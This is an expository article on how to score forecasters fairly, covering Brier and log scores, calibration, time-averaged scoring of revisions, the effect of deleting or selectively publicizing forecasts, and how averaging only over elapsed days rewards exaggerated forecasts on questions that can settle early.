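# Scoring forecasters who revise, delete or selectively publicize their predictions

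## Forecasts, scores and track records

A forecast is a statement about an outcome nobody yet knows. A track record is a forecaster's past forecasts together with their outcomes, which other people use to judge the forecaster's skill. Meteorologists were arguing about how to grade weather forecasts in the nineteenth century. In 2011 the US intelligence community began a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, and websites such as Metaculus now publish questions on which anyone can enter a probability. A track record can mislead even when the forecaster really made every forecast in it, because forecasters often have some control over which forecasts it contains and which version of each one counts.

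### What makes a forecast scorable

Most statements about the future are too vague to grade. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. A forecaster whose prediction has failed can also claim that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Experts have reason to like this latitude. When Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists for a book published in 2005, he had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation.

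A scorable forecast needs a probability, a date, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule set in advance for what will count as the event having happened. A question is resolved when it is officially settled after its outcome is known. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should define their terms, name an authoritative source, and say what happens if that source stops publishing. They also set the date after which nobody can update a forecast. The guidelines include Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test, which checks whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively whether the criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test. A question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 does much better.

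Even carefully drafted forecasting questions fairly often end without a declared outcome. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that roughly 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled.

### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the rule in 1950 in a form that runs from 0 to 2 for yes-or-no events. The figures here use the now common version, which halves his scores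 and runs from 0 to 1.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. A 70% forecast earns −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the rule to I. J. Good in 1952. It differs from the Brier score mainly in its heavier penalty for misplaced certainty. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has a log score of minus infinity. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong.

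Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Brier wanted this property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out what the scheme would reward than to analyse the weather.

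An alternative is to score forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, so an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus tests this naive score on whether a fair die will land on six, where the honest forecast is one in six, about 17%. The table adds the Brier score and a forecast of 0%, and shows the expected score for each forecast.

| Forecast for a six | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
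|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 0.167 | minus infinity |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Under the naive score, the forecaster does best by claiming that a six is impossible, which the forecaster knows to be false. If you believe the probability is q and report p, your expected naive score is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so it is always highest at one end, 0 or 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove the same thing for the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which is one minus the average naive score. Your expected Brier score, where lower is better, is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². You cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

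A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, players in second or third place near the end do better by exaggerating their probabilities and hoping to get lucky. When MacKay was leading with a few matches left in 2010, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead.

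### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events occur about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster said 30%, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses. Brier's paper includes an early example of poor calibration, a series of 85 rain forecasts in which it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more.

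Good calibration is compatible with knowing very little. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters who are both calibrated in the long run, although one has a perfect Brier score of 0. Someone who says 50% every day in a place where it rains every other day is calibrated too, and scores 0.25. The missing ingredient is refinement, the ability to sort occasions into those where the event is likely and those where it is not. The Brier score splits into these parts once the forecasts are grouped into bins of similar probability:

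Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast in each bin and the frequency observed there. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, and the forecaster cannot influence it. Bosse and colleagues scored AI models on 1,499 questions and found that GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018) but a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149), because its refinement was lower.

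The uncertainty term also makes raw average scores from different sets of questions a poor guide to who forecasts better. A forecaster who knows only how often it rains scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their average by skipping the uncertain ones, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows.

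### How many questions it takes

On questions whose true probability is 50%, a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A rival who always says 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, or 0.26 on average. On any single question, the worse forecaster has an even chance of getting the better score.

Adding questions reduces the role of luck, but slowly. The rival's average disadvantage stays at 0.01, while the standard deviation of that average starts at 0.1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The two are equal after 100 questions, and MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster still wins about 16% of the time at that point, falling to about 2% after 400 questions. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 1,600 questions to beat a rival who is only 5 points off that reliably, because halving the error halves the standard deviation but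 quarters the disadvantage.

Comparing real forecasters is harder because nobody knows the true probabilities. For two people whose forecasts typically differ by about 10 percentage points, MacKay suggests that a gap of more than 0.02 in their average Brier scores over 100 questions is good evidence of a difference in skill. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

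Simulations give similar results. Bosse (2023), in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, drew true probabilities at random, gave one simulated forecaster the exact values and others noisy versions, and repeated the contest a thousand times. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the one with the exact values in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. Even these results assume independent questions, and ten questions that all depend on one election provide much less information than ten unrelated ones.

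Published rules of thumb for how many questions a comparison needs vary because they concern different gaps in skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* gives a figure on the order of 100 questions for telling forecasters apart reliably, while FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives more than 1,000 hard questions for separating a good forecaster from a great one. Long records do identify skill. The Good Judgment Project, which won the intelligence community's tournament, moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams each year. Tetlock and colleagues report that these forecasters did not fall back toward the average the following year, as they would have if their earlier results had been luck.

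### Ten forecasts and three scores

These calculations assume that the record contains every forecast and that a fair rule determines which version of each is scored. Suppose a forecaster gives ten forecasts of 70% and seven of the events happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has a mean Brier score of 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. If the forecaster deletes the three misses, the score falls to 0.09. The forecaster could instead keep all ten but move each to 99% or 1% at the last minute, when the result is practically known. If the record counts only those final numbers and every move is in the right direction, the score falls to 0.0001.

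| What the record counts | Forecasts | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, as first stated | 10 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| The seven hits, with the misses deleted | 7 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Only the last-minute revisions | 10 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The forecaster's skill is the same in every row, but deleting three forecasts improves the Brier score by 0.12. That is more than twice the 0.045 gap between the best and worst AI forecasters that Bosse and colleagues ran on their full question set. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of deletion. A forecaster who makes 1,000 forecasts of 70% and deletes the 300 misses still has a Brier score of 0.09.

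Deletion also undoes the incentive that proper scores are meant to create. A forecaster who can delete every miss does best by forecasting 100% for everything, since every remaining forecast will score a perfect 0. Deleting every miss does leave a trace in the calibration. At 70%, a calibrated forecaster has about an 8% chance of getting seven hits out of seven, which could pass for slight underconfidence, but only about a one in 1,800 chance of getting 21 out of 21. Deleting only some of the misses would leave a much fainter trace.

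Revising a forecast, by contrast, is good practice. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions and found that the most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps. This may be partly because better forecasters follow the news more closely. In an experiment reported in Scientific American, researchers gave a randomly chosen half of their subjects an hour of training, and the trained group then made smaller, more frequent updates and was more accurate. The training may have improved accuracy in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of updating.

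Scoring should give forecasters fair credit for their revisions. Moving from 70% to 90% on early evidence, weeks before the crowd, is valuable, while moving to 99% an hour before the announcement adds almost nothing. If the record keeps each forecast with its date, scorers can decide afterwards how to weight the forecasts, but they can't if each revision overwrites the last. Many platforms use a time-averaged score, which averages the scores of a forecaster's standing forecast over the life of the question. The standing forecast is the latest one, and it counts until the forecaster changes or withdraws it.

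Deleting a forecast does more damage than revising it, because deletion removes both the probability and the outcome from the record. A reader cannot recompute the score and may not know that the forecast existed.

Selective publicity means showing some forecasts and not others because of how they turned out. It can leave the record untouched. The forecaster in the example might keep all ten forecasts on a public website but mention only the seven hits in interviews. The hits alone give a score of 0.09, but anyone who finds the website can work out the score of 0.21 for all ten. If the full list exists only in private notes, the public is no better off than if the forecaster had deleted the misses.

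## Scoring a forecast that is revised

Forecasting questions often stay open for months, and good forecasters revise their estimates as news arrives. In the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, the median question lasted 81 days. In Atanasov and colleagues' study, the average forecaster submitted two forecasts per question, an initial estimate and one update. Scorers have to combine both forecasts and their dates into one score.

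### Which version counts

Scoring only the first forecast gives forecasters no reason to revise, and someone who answered on the opening day competes with people who waited for two months of news. Scoring only the last forecast gives no credit for being right early and rewards last-minute moves to 99% or 1%.

A spot score grades whichever forecast was standing at one moment. Metaculus usually picks the moment when it reveals its Community Prediction, a time-weighted median of all users' forecasts. Many tournament questions hide this number at first, because users could get decent scores just by copying it. Everyone has had the same time to follow the news, but forecasts they held before or after that moment don't count, and people who had not yet made a forecast get no score.

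The main alternative is to average the score over time. Metaculus does this to the second, so a forecast that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

Time-averaging keeps a proper score proper as long as the scorer fixes the weight of each day in advance. Your honest probability gives the best expected score today and on every later day the forecast stands, so it is the best report regardless of how long the forecast lasts or how much each day counts. This argument fails for questions that can settle early, because the number of scored days then depends on the outcome.

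### Averaging over the days

Suppose a yes-or-no question is open for five days, and the event then happens. A forecaster makes no forecast on day one, says 40% on day two and 70% on day three, keeps it at 70% on day four, and says 80% on day five. The Brier scores for days two to five are 0.36, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04. The forecaster's coverage is 80%, because they had a forecast in place on four of the five days.

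*Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of averaging such scores. The table gives the formulas on the 0 to 1 scale, where T is the number of days the question was open, A is the number of days with a standing forecast, s(t) is the Brier score on day t, and w(t) is the weight of day t.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Daily-average Brier score | Sum of s(t) over the A active days, divided by A | 0.145 |
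| Mean daily Brier score | Sum of s(t) over all T days, divided by T, using the crowd's average score on days without a forecast | 0.156 |
| Ignorance-prior Brier score | The same, but using 0.25 on days without a forecast | 0.166 |
| Time-weighted Brier score | Sum of w(t) × s(t) over all T days, divided by the sum of w(t), using 0.25 on days without a forecast | 0.120 |

The mean daily score in the table assumes the crowd scored 0.20 on day one. The time-weighted score uses linear weights, so day one counts once and day five counts five times: (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.04) / 15 = 0.12. The first forecast alone scores 0.36, a spot score on day three is 0.09, and the last forecast alone scores 0.04.

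The daily-average score leaves out day one. Someone who joined on day five and forecast 80% would score 0.04, much better than the forecaster who had been working on the question since day two.

The Good Judgment Project used the mean daily score to give its forecasters a reason to start early. On days when a forecaster had no forecast in place, they received the average score of the other forecasters in their experimental group. This differs from the score of the group's average forecast, which is never worse and usually better. Forecasters should then start as soon as they expect to beat the group's average score. Schuler and colleagues object that the group improves as news comes in, so latecomers benefit from other people's work. The ignorance-prior score avoids this by giving latecomers the score for a 50% forecast, so anyone who expects to beat that score should start right away.

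Metaculus counts a day without a forecast as zero. On its Baseline score, this is equivalent to forecasting 50%. On its Peer score, which compares forecasters on the same question, it is equivalent to matching the average of the others.

Linear weights put about three quarters of the total on the second half of a 90-day question. Schuler and colleagues also try weights that grow with the square root of time, jump halfway through, or grow exponentially. They suggest choosing the curve according to how quickly useful information arrives. Their example for the exponential curve is a match that stays 0–0 until a last-minute goal. Exponential weights put about 63% of the total on the final day, so using them is close to scoring only the last forecast.

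### Should late errors count more?

Schuler and colleagues want late errors to count more because forecasting usually gets easier as information accumulates, and a mistake on an easy forecast is better evidence of poor ability than a mistake on a hard one. They therefore rank a forecaster who was wrong early and right late above one who was right early and wrong late. The second forecaster's good start was probably luck, because a skilled forecaster would have had no reason to move away from the right answer.

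The choice of weights can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose again that the event happens after five days. An early forecaster says 80% for three days and then drops to 40%, while a late forecaster says 40% for two days and then rises to 80%. With equal weights, both score 0.168. Weights that rise linearly from one to five give the early forecaster 0.232 and the late one 0.104, and weights that fall from five to one swap the two scores.

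To find out which score best identifies able forecasters, Schuler and colleagues simulated 200 forecasters answering 10 questions over 90 days. They repeated this 1,000 times in each of 16 conditions, which varied how information arrived and how often forecasters delayed their first forecast. They assigned each simulated forecaster a level of ability and checked how closely each score tracked it. Every score that penalized or filled the gaps did better on average than the daily-average score. The differences among those scores were small on average, but most of the rising weights, though not the exponential ones, gave steadier results across runs than equal weights did.

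The simulation assumes that questions get easier with time and that better forecasters start sooner and update more often. When Schuler and colleagues removed the correlations between ability and behaviour, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage, even over the daily average. They explain that these scores reflect ability partly through how late people start. The simulation's results are therefore only as reliable as its assumption that late starters are less skilled, which would be wrong for a busy expert who joins in the final week.

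They also scored real forecasts from the 2011–2015 tournament, a dataset of 414,168 scores for 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions. The ignorance-prior score and the linear time-weighted score agreed almost perfectly, with a regression coefficient of 0.99, where 1 would mean they matched. The coefficients between the daily average and the other scores were only 0.63 to 0.69. How a scorer treats the days before the first forecast seems to matter much more than whether later days get extra weight.

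This choice also affects what researchers conclude about training. Probability training and teamwork were linked to slightly better daily-average scores, but Schuler and colleagues found no such link for scores that account for timing. They suggest that training and team meetings take time, which could delay forecasts.

Their main empirical argument for linear weights is that these weights gave the best scores to the Good Judgment Project's elite teams, whose members are known as superforecasters. This is weak evidence because it assumes that a good score should favour superforecasters. Superforecasters are also unusually active. In Atanasov and colleagues' study, they submitted 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for ordinary forecasters, and frequent updating helps most near the end of a question, when linear weights are largest.

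The opposite view is that early accuracy is worth more because people can act on it. A company that must decide in March whether to build a factory cannot use an excellent forecast that arrives in December. Schuler and colleagues reply that early forecasts lead to consistently good decisions only when they come from skill, since lucky early forecasts will eventually be followed by unlucky ones. They add that managers often reverse decisions in response to later, worse forecasts. The point about luck is true, but it applies to any score on a single question. Over many questions the luck averages out whichever days the score weights most, and a forecaster who is reliably right early is still more useful to the company.

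Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, compare eight ways of combining a crowd's forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions. They score each method at an early, a middle and a late date, with weights that fall over time to reward early, prescient forecasts. The methods finish in the same order when the three dates are weighted equally. Falling weights suit a reader who wants useful forecasts, while rising weights suit one who wants to measure ability and accepts the argument about easier conditions. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a public record that serves both purposes.

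### One well-timed prediction

All of these averages assume that forecasters care about their score. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies a forecaster who only wants to be hired. A politician watches the forecaster's predictions during the current election campaign, then decides whether to employ the forecaster for the next one. The forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, and in each period receives a private clue about who will win. A good forecaster's clues are right more often than a bad one's, but either type can report anything.

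A good forecaster's clues point the same way more often than a bad one's, but the politician can't see the clues, and any forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the same report. Deb and colleagues prove that, if the politician does not randomize, the best policy is to ask for one prediction of the winner at a well-chosen date, hire the forecaster if that prediction is right, and ignore everything else.

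The proof relies on the hiring decision being yes or no. If some sequence of reports got the forecaster hired whoever won, every forecaster, good or bad, would submit it, and the politician would learn nothing. So each useful sequence must lead to a job only if one particular side wins, and forecasters will choose a sequence tied to the side they think more likely to win. However complicated the hiring policy is, the forecaster makes a single bet on who will win, and the politician can choose only when the forecaster makes it.

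The best date to score a forecast is often well before the election. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time and a bad forecaster's 60%, and each predicts the side that most of their clues favour.

| Clues received | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 points |

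The gap between the good and the bad forecaster is widest when they have about five clues. With only one clue, even the good forecaster is often wrong, and by the time both have 21, the bad forecaster does almost as well.

If the politician can randomize, the optimal policy rewards early accuracy. Deb and colleagues work this out for three periods. With the same 80% and 60% clues, the politician should always hire someone who predicts correctly after two clues, but hire someone who waits for the third clue and then predicts correctly only 83% of the time. Forecasters whose first two clues agree will predict immediately, and good forecasters get matching clues more often. Randomizing widens the gap between the two types' chances of being hired only slightly, from 24.8 points under the best policy without randomization to 25.3.

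The result about a single prediction holds for many kinds of forecasters and information, but only when the outcome has two possibilities. With more outcomes, the politician could ask more complicated questions, and Deb and colleagues do not know the best policy. Their model also covers only one event and a decision to hire or not. It has little relevance to a record of 100 questions under a proper score, where forecasters who care about the score have a reason to be honest every day and the daily averages use far more of the evidence. The model is more relevant to a pundit who has commented on one election for a year. A politician who chose a date beforehand would hold the pundit to one statement, so the pundit could not pick the best of fifty afterwards.

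### What the revisions reveal

A series of revisions can also provide evidence about the forecaster's reasoning, even if nobody knows what the right probability was on each day. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the fact that rational forecasters cannot predict the direction of their own next revision, because a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today.

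A forecast's movement is the sum of its squared changes. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. This is also the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects to get from the current forecast. For a rational forecaster, total movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the question resolves, so a rational forecaster who started at 50% should have an average movement of 0.25.

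The proof takes a few lines. When a forecast changes from p to r, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

For a rational forecaster, the average value of r is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average at every step, whatever the news. It is positive when a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so excess movement in this test means that a forecaster keeps revising back towards 50%.

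Consider a forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 90% and finally 100%, when the event happens.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 40% to 90% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The total movement is about twice the expected amount, and nearly all of the excess comes from the drop from 80% to 40%. This does not show that the forecaster was irrational, because the equality holds only on average and even perfectly rational forecasters often miss it on a single question. For example, if you toss two coins in turn and forecast the chance of two heads, you start at 25%. If you get a head and then a tail, you correctly move to 50% and then to 0%, a movement of 0.31 against an expected 0.19.

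Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement on one question would be suspicious. They prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% will have movement above 2.07 at most 5% of the time, whatever the pattern of news. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31. In a more ordinary simulated case, with many independent pieces of evidence that each point the right way 75% of the time, the 5% limit was about 0.65. A movement of 0.51 is below all three limits.

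Very small movement on a single question proves even less. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe before election day. If they don't make one, a rational forecast might rise from 50% to 100% in 50 steps of one point, for a total movement of 0.005.

The test becomes useful when it combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use enough questions for the movements to add up to at least 3, which takes about 12 questions for a rational forecaster who starts each one at 50%. They applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters on nearly 300 questions from the geopolitical tournament and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this looks like a personal habit. Careless reporting adds some movement, but they estimate that only implausibly large errors could produce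 the whole 20%. In the betting market Betfair, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after they removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

Passing the test is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who misses important news but reasons sensibly about the rest will pass. The test can also mislead when revisions are missing from the record. If the forecaster in the table deletes the embarrassing 40%, leaving 50%, 80%, 90% and 100%, movement drops from 0.51 to 0.11. A record full of such edits would show too little movement for a rational forecaster. That pattern would justify a closer look, although honest forecasters who react too slowly to news would also produce it.

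### Small and frequent updates

Atanasov and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and small, frequent updates in 515 forecasters who had each updated on at least ten questions. They measured how often each person revised, how large the revisions were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. To avoid explaining scores with the forecasts that produced them, they randomly split each person's questions in half and used revisions in one half to predict accuracy in the other.

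Forecasters who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Those who made large, frequent updates scored 0.187, and those who made small, infrequent ones scored 0.197. Re-entering an unchanged forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

Small updates and frequent updates seem to indicate different strengths. Forecasters who moved in small steps had better first forecasts. Frequent updaters were no better than average at the start, but had better last forecasts. Scoring only the first forecast will therefore tend to favour people who make small updates, and scoring only the last will favour people who update often. Averaging scores over time gives credit for both.

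Good forecasters made smaller updates because their first estimates needed less correction, so their example is not a reason for others to shrink their updates. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if every update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the updates made Brier scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20–30% improved the scores by only 0.3%.

This can be true even though Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters from the same tournament moved too much, because a forecaster can swing back and forth too much and still finish too close to 50%. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who give too little weight to what they already knew would behave this way, since each new piece of evidence moves them too far. Atanasov and colleagues also ran a version of the movement test and found that only the forecasters who updated in small steps had about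 the right amount of movement.

Revision patterns could help in judging forecasters whose questions have not resolved, since computing them doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They are also very stable, with a correlation between the two halves of a person's questions of 0.98 for the frequency of updates and 0.79 for their size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. But past accuracy was the best predictor of future accuracy, and adding revision patterns improved the prediction only a little. The situations in the tournament's geopolitical questions mostly changed gradually, so the results may not carry over to sports or drug trials, where one event can justify a large revision.

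The tournament's forecasters also had no reason to fake their updating, because nobody was judging them on it. If employers started hiring people who make small, frequent revisions, anyone could imitate them by changing each forecast by one point every Monday, just as the forecasters in Deb and colleagues' model can fake consistency.

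## Questions that can be settled early

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. Such a question can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but No only when the deadline passes. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, sorted 2,005 yes-or-no Metaculus questions by hand and found 798 of this kind, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Another 775 had a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election.

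On questions that can come true early, a time average that counts only the elapsed days rewards exaggeration.

### Why a 10% belief becomes a 74% forecast

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen show how much early settlement can reward exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after a question opens. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a full year. You report p for the first two weeks and 0% after that, and your score is your average Brier score over the days the question was open.

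If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks and you score (1 − p)². If it doesn't, you score p² for two weeks, but 50 weeks of perfect forecasts then dilute this to (2/52) × p². Your expected score is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), which is 74%. The honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, about three times as bad as the 0.026 from reporting 74%. Exaggerating improves the expected score because a false alarm adds almost nothing once it is averaged with the rest of the year.

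More generally, if the true probability is q and the risky period is a share f of the scheduled time, the best report is q / (q + (1 − q)f). As f shrinks, this approaches 100% however small q is. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. The paper gives 99.86% for this case, but it uses 1 in the formula instead of 0.01. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the best report, because your report doesn't affect the crowd's score.

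The same flaw can make methods for combining forecasts look better than they are. The Good Judgment Project pushed its combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. If an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the time a question is open and no chance after that, the best forecast under this score is 75%, so extremizing an accurate 60% would look like an improvement. Sempere and Lawsen guess that this had only a small effect on the project's results. The project's superforecasters beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%, which is too much for the flaw to explain.

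Sempere and Lawsen also looked for signs of exaggeration in practice. On a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand within about six months, the crowd's forecast started high and then fell. A rule of thumb based only on his 2,346 days in office would have started at about 7%. But Prayut was facing mass protests at the time, so the high forecasts may have been honest. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters exaggerate deliberately. Forecasters may learn from their scores and drift towards whatever earns good ones, or those who happen to exaggerate may end up with the best scores.

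### Fixing the weights in advance

The remedy is to divide by the scheduled length of the question, whenever it actually closes. In the example, the score for an event that happens after two weeks becomes (2/52) × (1 − p)², and the expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

The factor in front no longer depends on the outcome, and the part in brackets is an ordinary expected Brier score, so the best report is 10% again.

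Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close, so every day keeps the weight it had at the start. Without this rule, users could raise their expected scores on a question about a Moon landing before 2030 by forecasting close to 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

The drawback is that being right early gets few points. On Metaculus' Baseline score, a forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens. A user who holds that forecast on a four-year question scores only 17 if the event happens after one year. This confuses new users often enough that Metaculus has an FAQ entry called "Why did I get a small score when I was right?" Metaculus calls its rule score truncation, although Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice of averaging the score only over the time until the question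 closes.

A zero is a perfect score on the Brier scale. These zeros still don't distort forecasters' incentives, because forecasters can't change them, but they make questions that settle early look easy. This is another reason to compare forecasters only on the same questions.

Good Judgment Open, the public site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, seems to have kept the flawed average. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, a question about an event "before" a date generally closes as soon as the event happens. The Brier score on a user's profile is averaged over the days on which they had a forecast, so it rewards exaggeration on these questions.

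The site's leaderboards use a different score, which multiplies the gap between a user's average and the crowd's by the percentage of "possible days" on which the user had a forecast. The FAQ doesn't specify whether possible days run to the scheduled end or to the closing date. Sempere and Lawsen took it to be the closing date, in which case someone who forecasts from the start of a 100-day question that closes on day 10 gets credit for 100% participation. Nothing in the FAQ suggests that this has changed.

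When contacted, Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA, which ran the intelligence community's tournament, but that other participants voted not to fix it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper score. Its public site also has "as of" questions, which avoid the problem because they ask how things will stand on a given date and generally stay open until then.

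### Weights that rise over time

Schuler and colleagues describe their time-weighted Brier score as strictly proper. This is true if the length of each question is fixed, as it was in their simulation. But the formula divides by the weights of the days on which the question was open, and there are fewer of those days when a question is settled early. This happens in one of their examples, a question about whether Elon Musk would buy Twitter, where the announcement comes before the scheduled end.

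In Sempere and Lawsen's example, linear weights make the distortion worse. In a 364-day question, the first 14 days carry all the weight if the event happens, but only 105 of 66,430 units (0.16%) if it doesn't.

| How the grader averages | Weight of the first two weeks if the event happens | Weight if it doesn't | Best report for a 10% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, days elapsed | 100% | 3.8% | 74% |
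| Linear weights, days elapsed | 100% | 0.16% | 99% |
| Equal weights, full schedule | 3.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Linear weights, full schedule | 0.16% | 0.16% | 10% |

Dividing by the total weight of all the scheduled days makes the linear score proper again, but a question that settles in its second week then carries almost no weight. Equal weights are a better choice for questions that can close early.

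New work still uses the elapsed-day average. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to test AI agents, averages an agent's daily scores over the days until a question resolves. This method would reward exaggerated forecasts on any question that an event can close early.

### Impatient forecasters

Even a score with fixed weights may fail to encourage honesty if forecasters care about when they receive it. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell who was asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook over a four-year period. The forecaster expected a lot of points if the answer was Yes, but a No would come only years later, when, the forecaster wrote, "likely, I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

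Hoga and Lehmann show that a forecaster who thinks this way should exaggerate. Their example is a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob, in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the series in the second game or the third, but she can lose it only in the third. Let q be the chance that she wins the series and e the chance that she wins it in the second game. If a forecaster values a score received after the second game 1 + r times as much as one received after the third, the best report is

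(q + er) / (1 + er)

If each game is a coin flip, q is 75% and e is 50%. A forecaster who values the earlier score 20% more should report 77% instead of 75%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the same forecaster should report 23% instead of 25%. The direction of the bias depends on which answer can arrive early. Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of when an event will happen, where impatient forecasters do best by shifting probability towards earlier dates.

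To see whether real forecasters do this, they compared the 798 Metaculus questions that could resolve Yes early with the 775 that had a fixed date. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so forecasters get their points sooner when the answer is an early Yes. Its cash prizes arrive at a fixed time, so they can't cause the effect.

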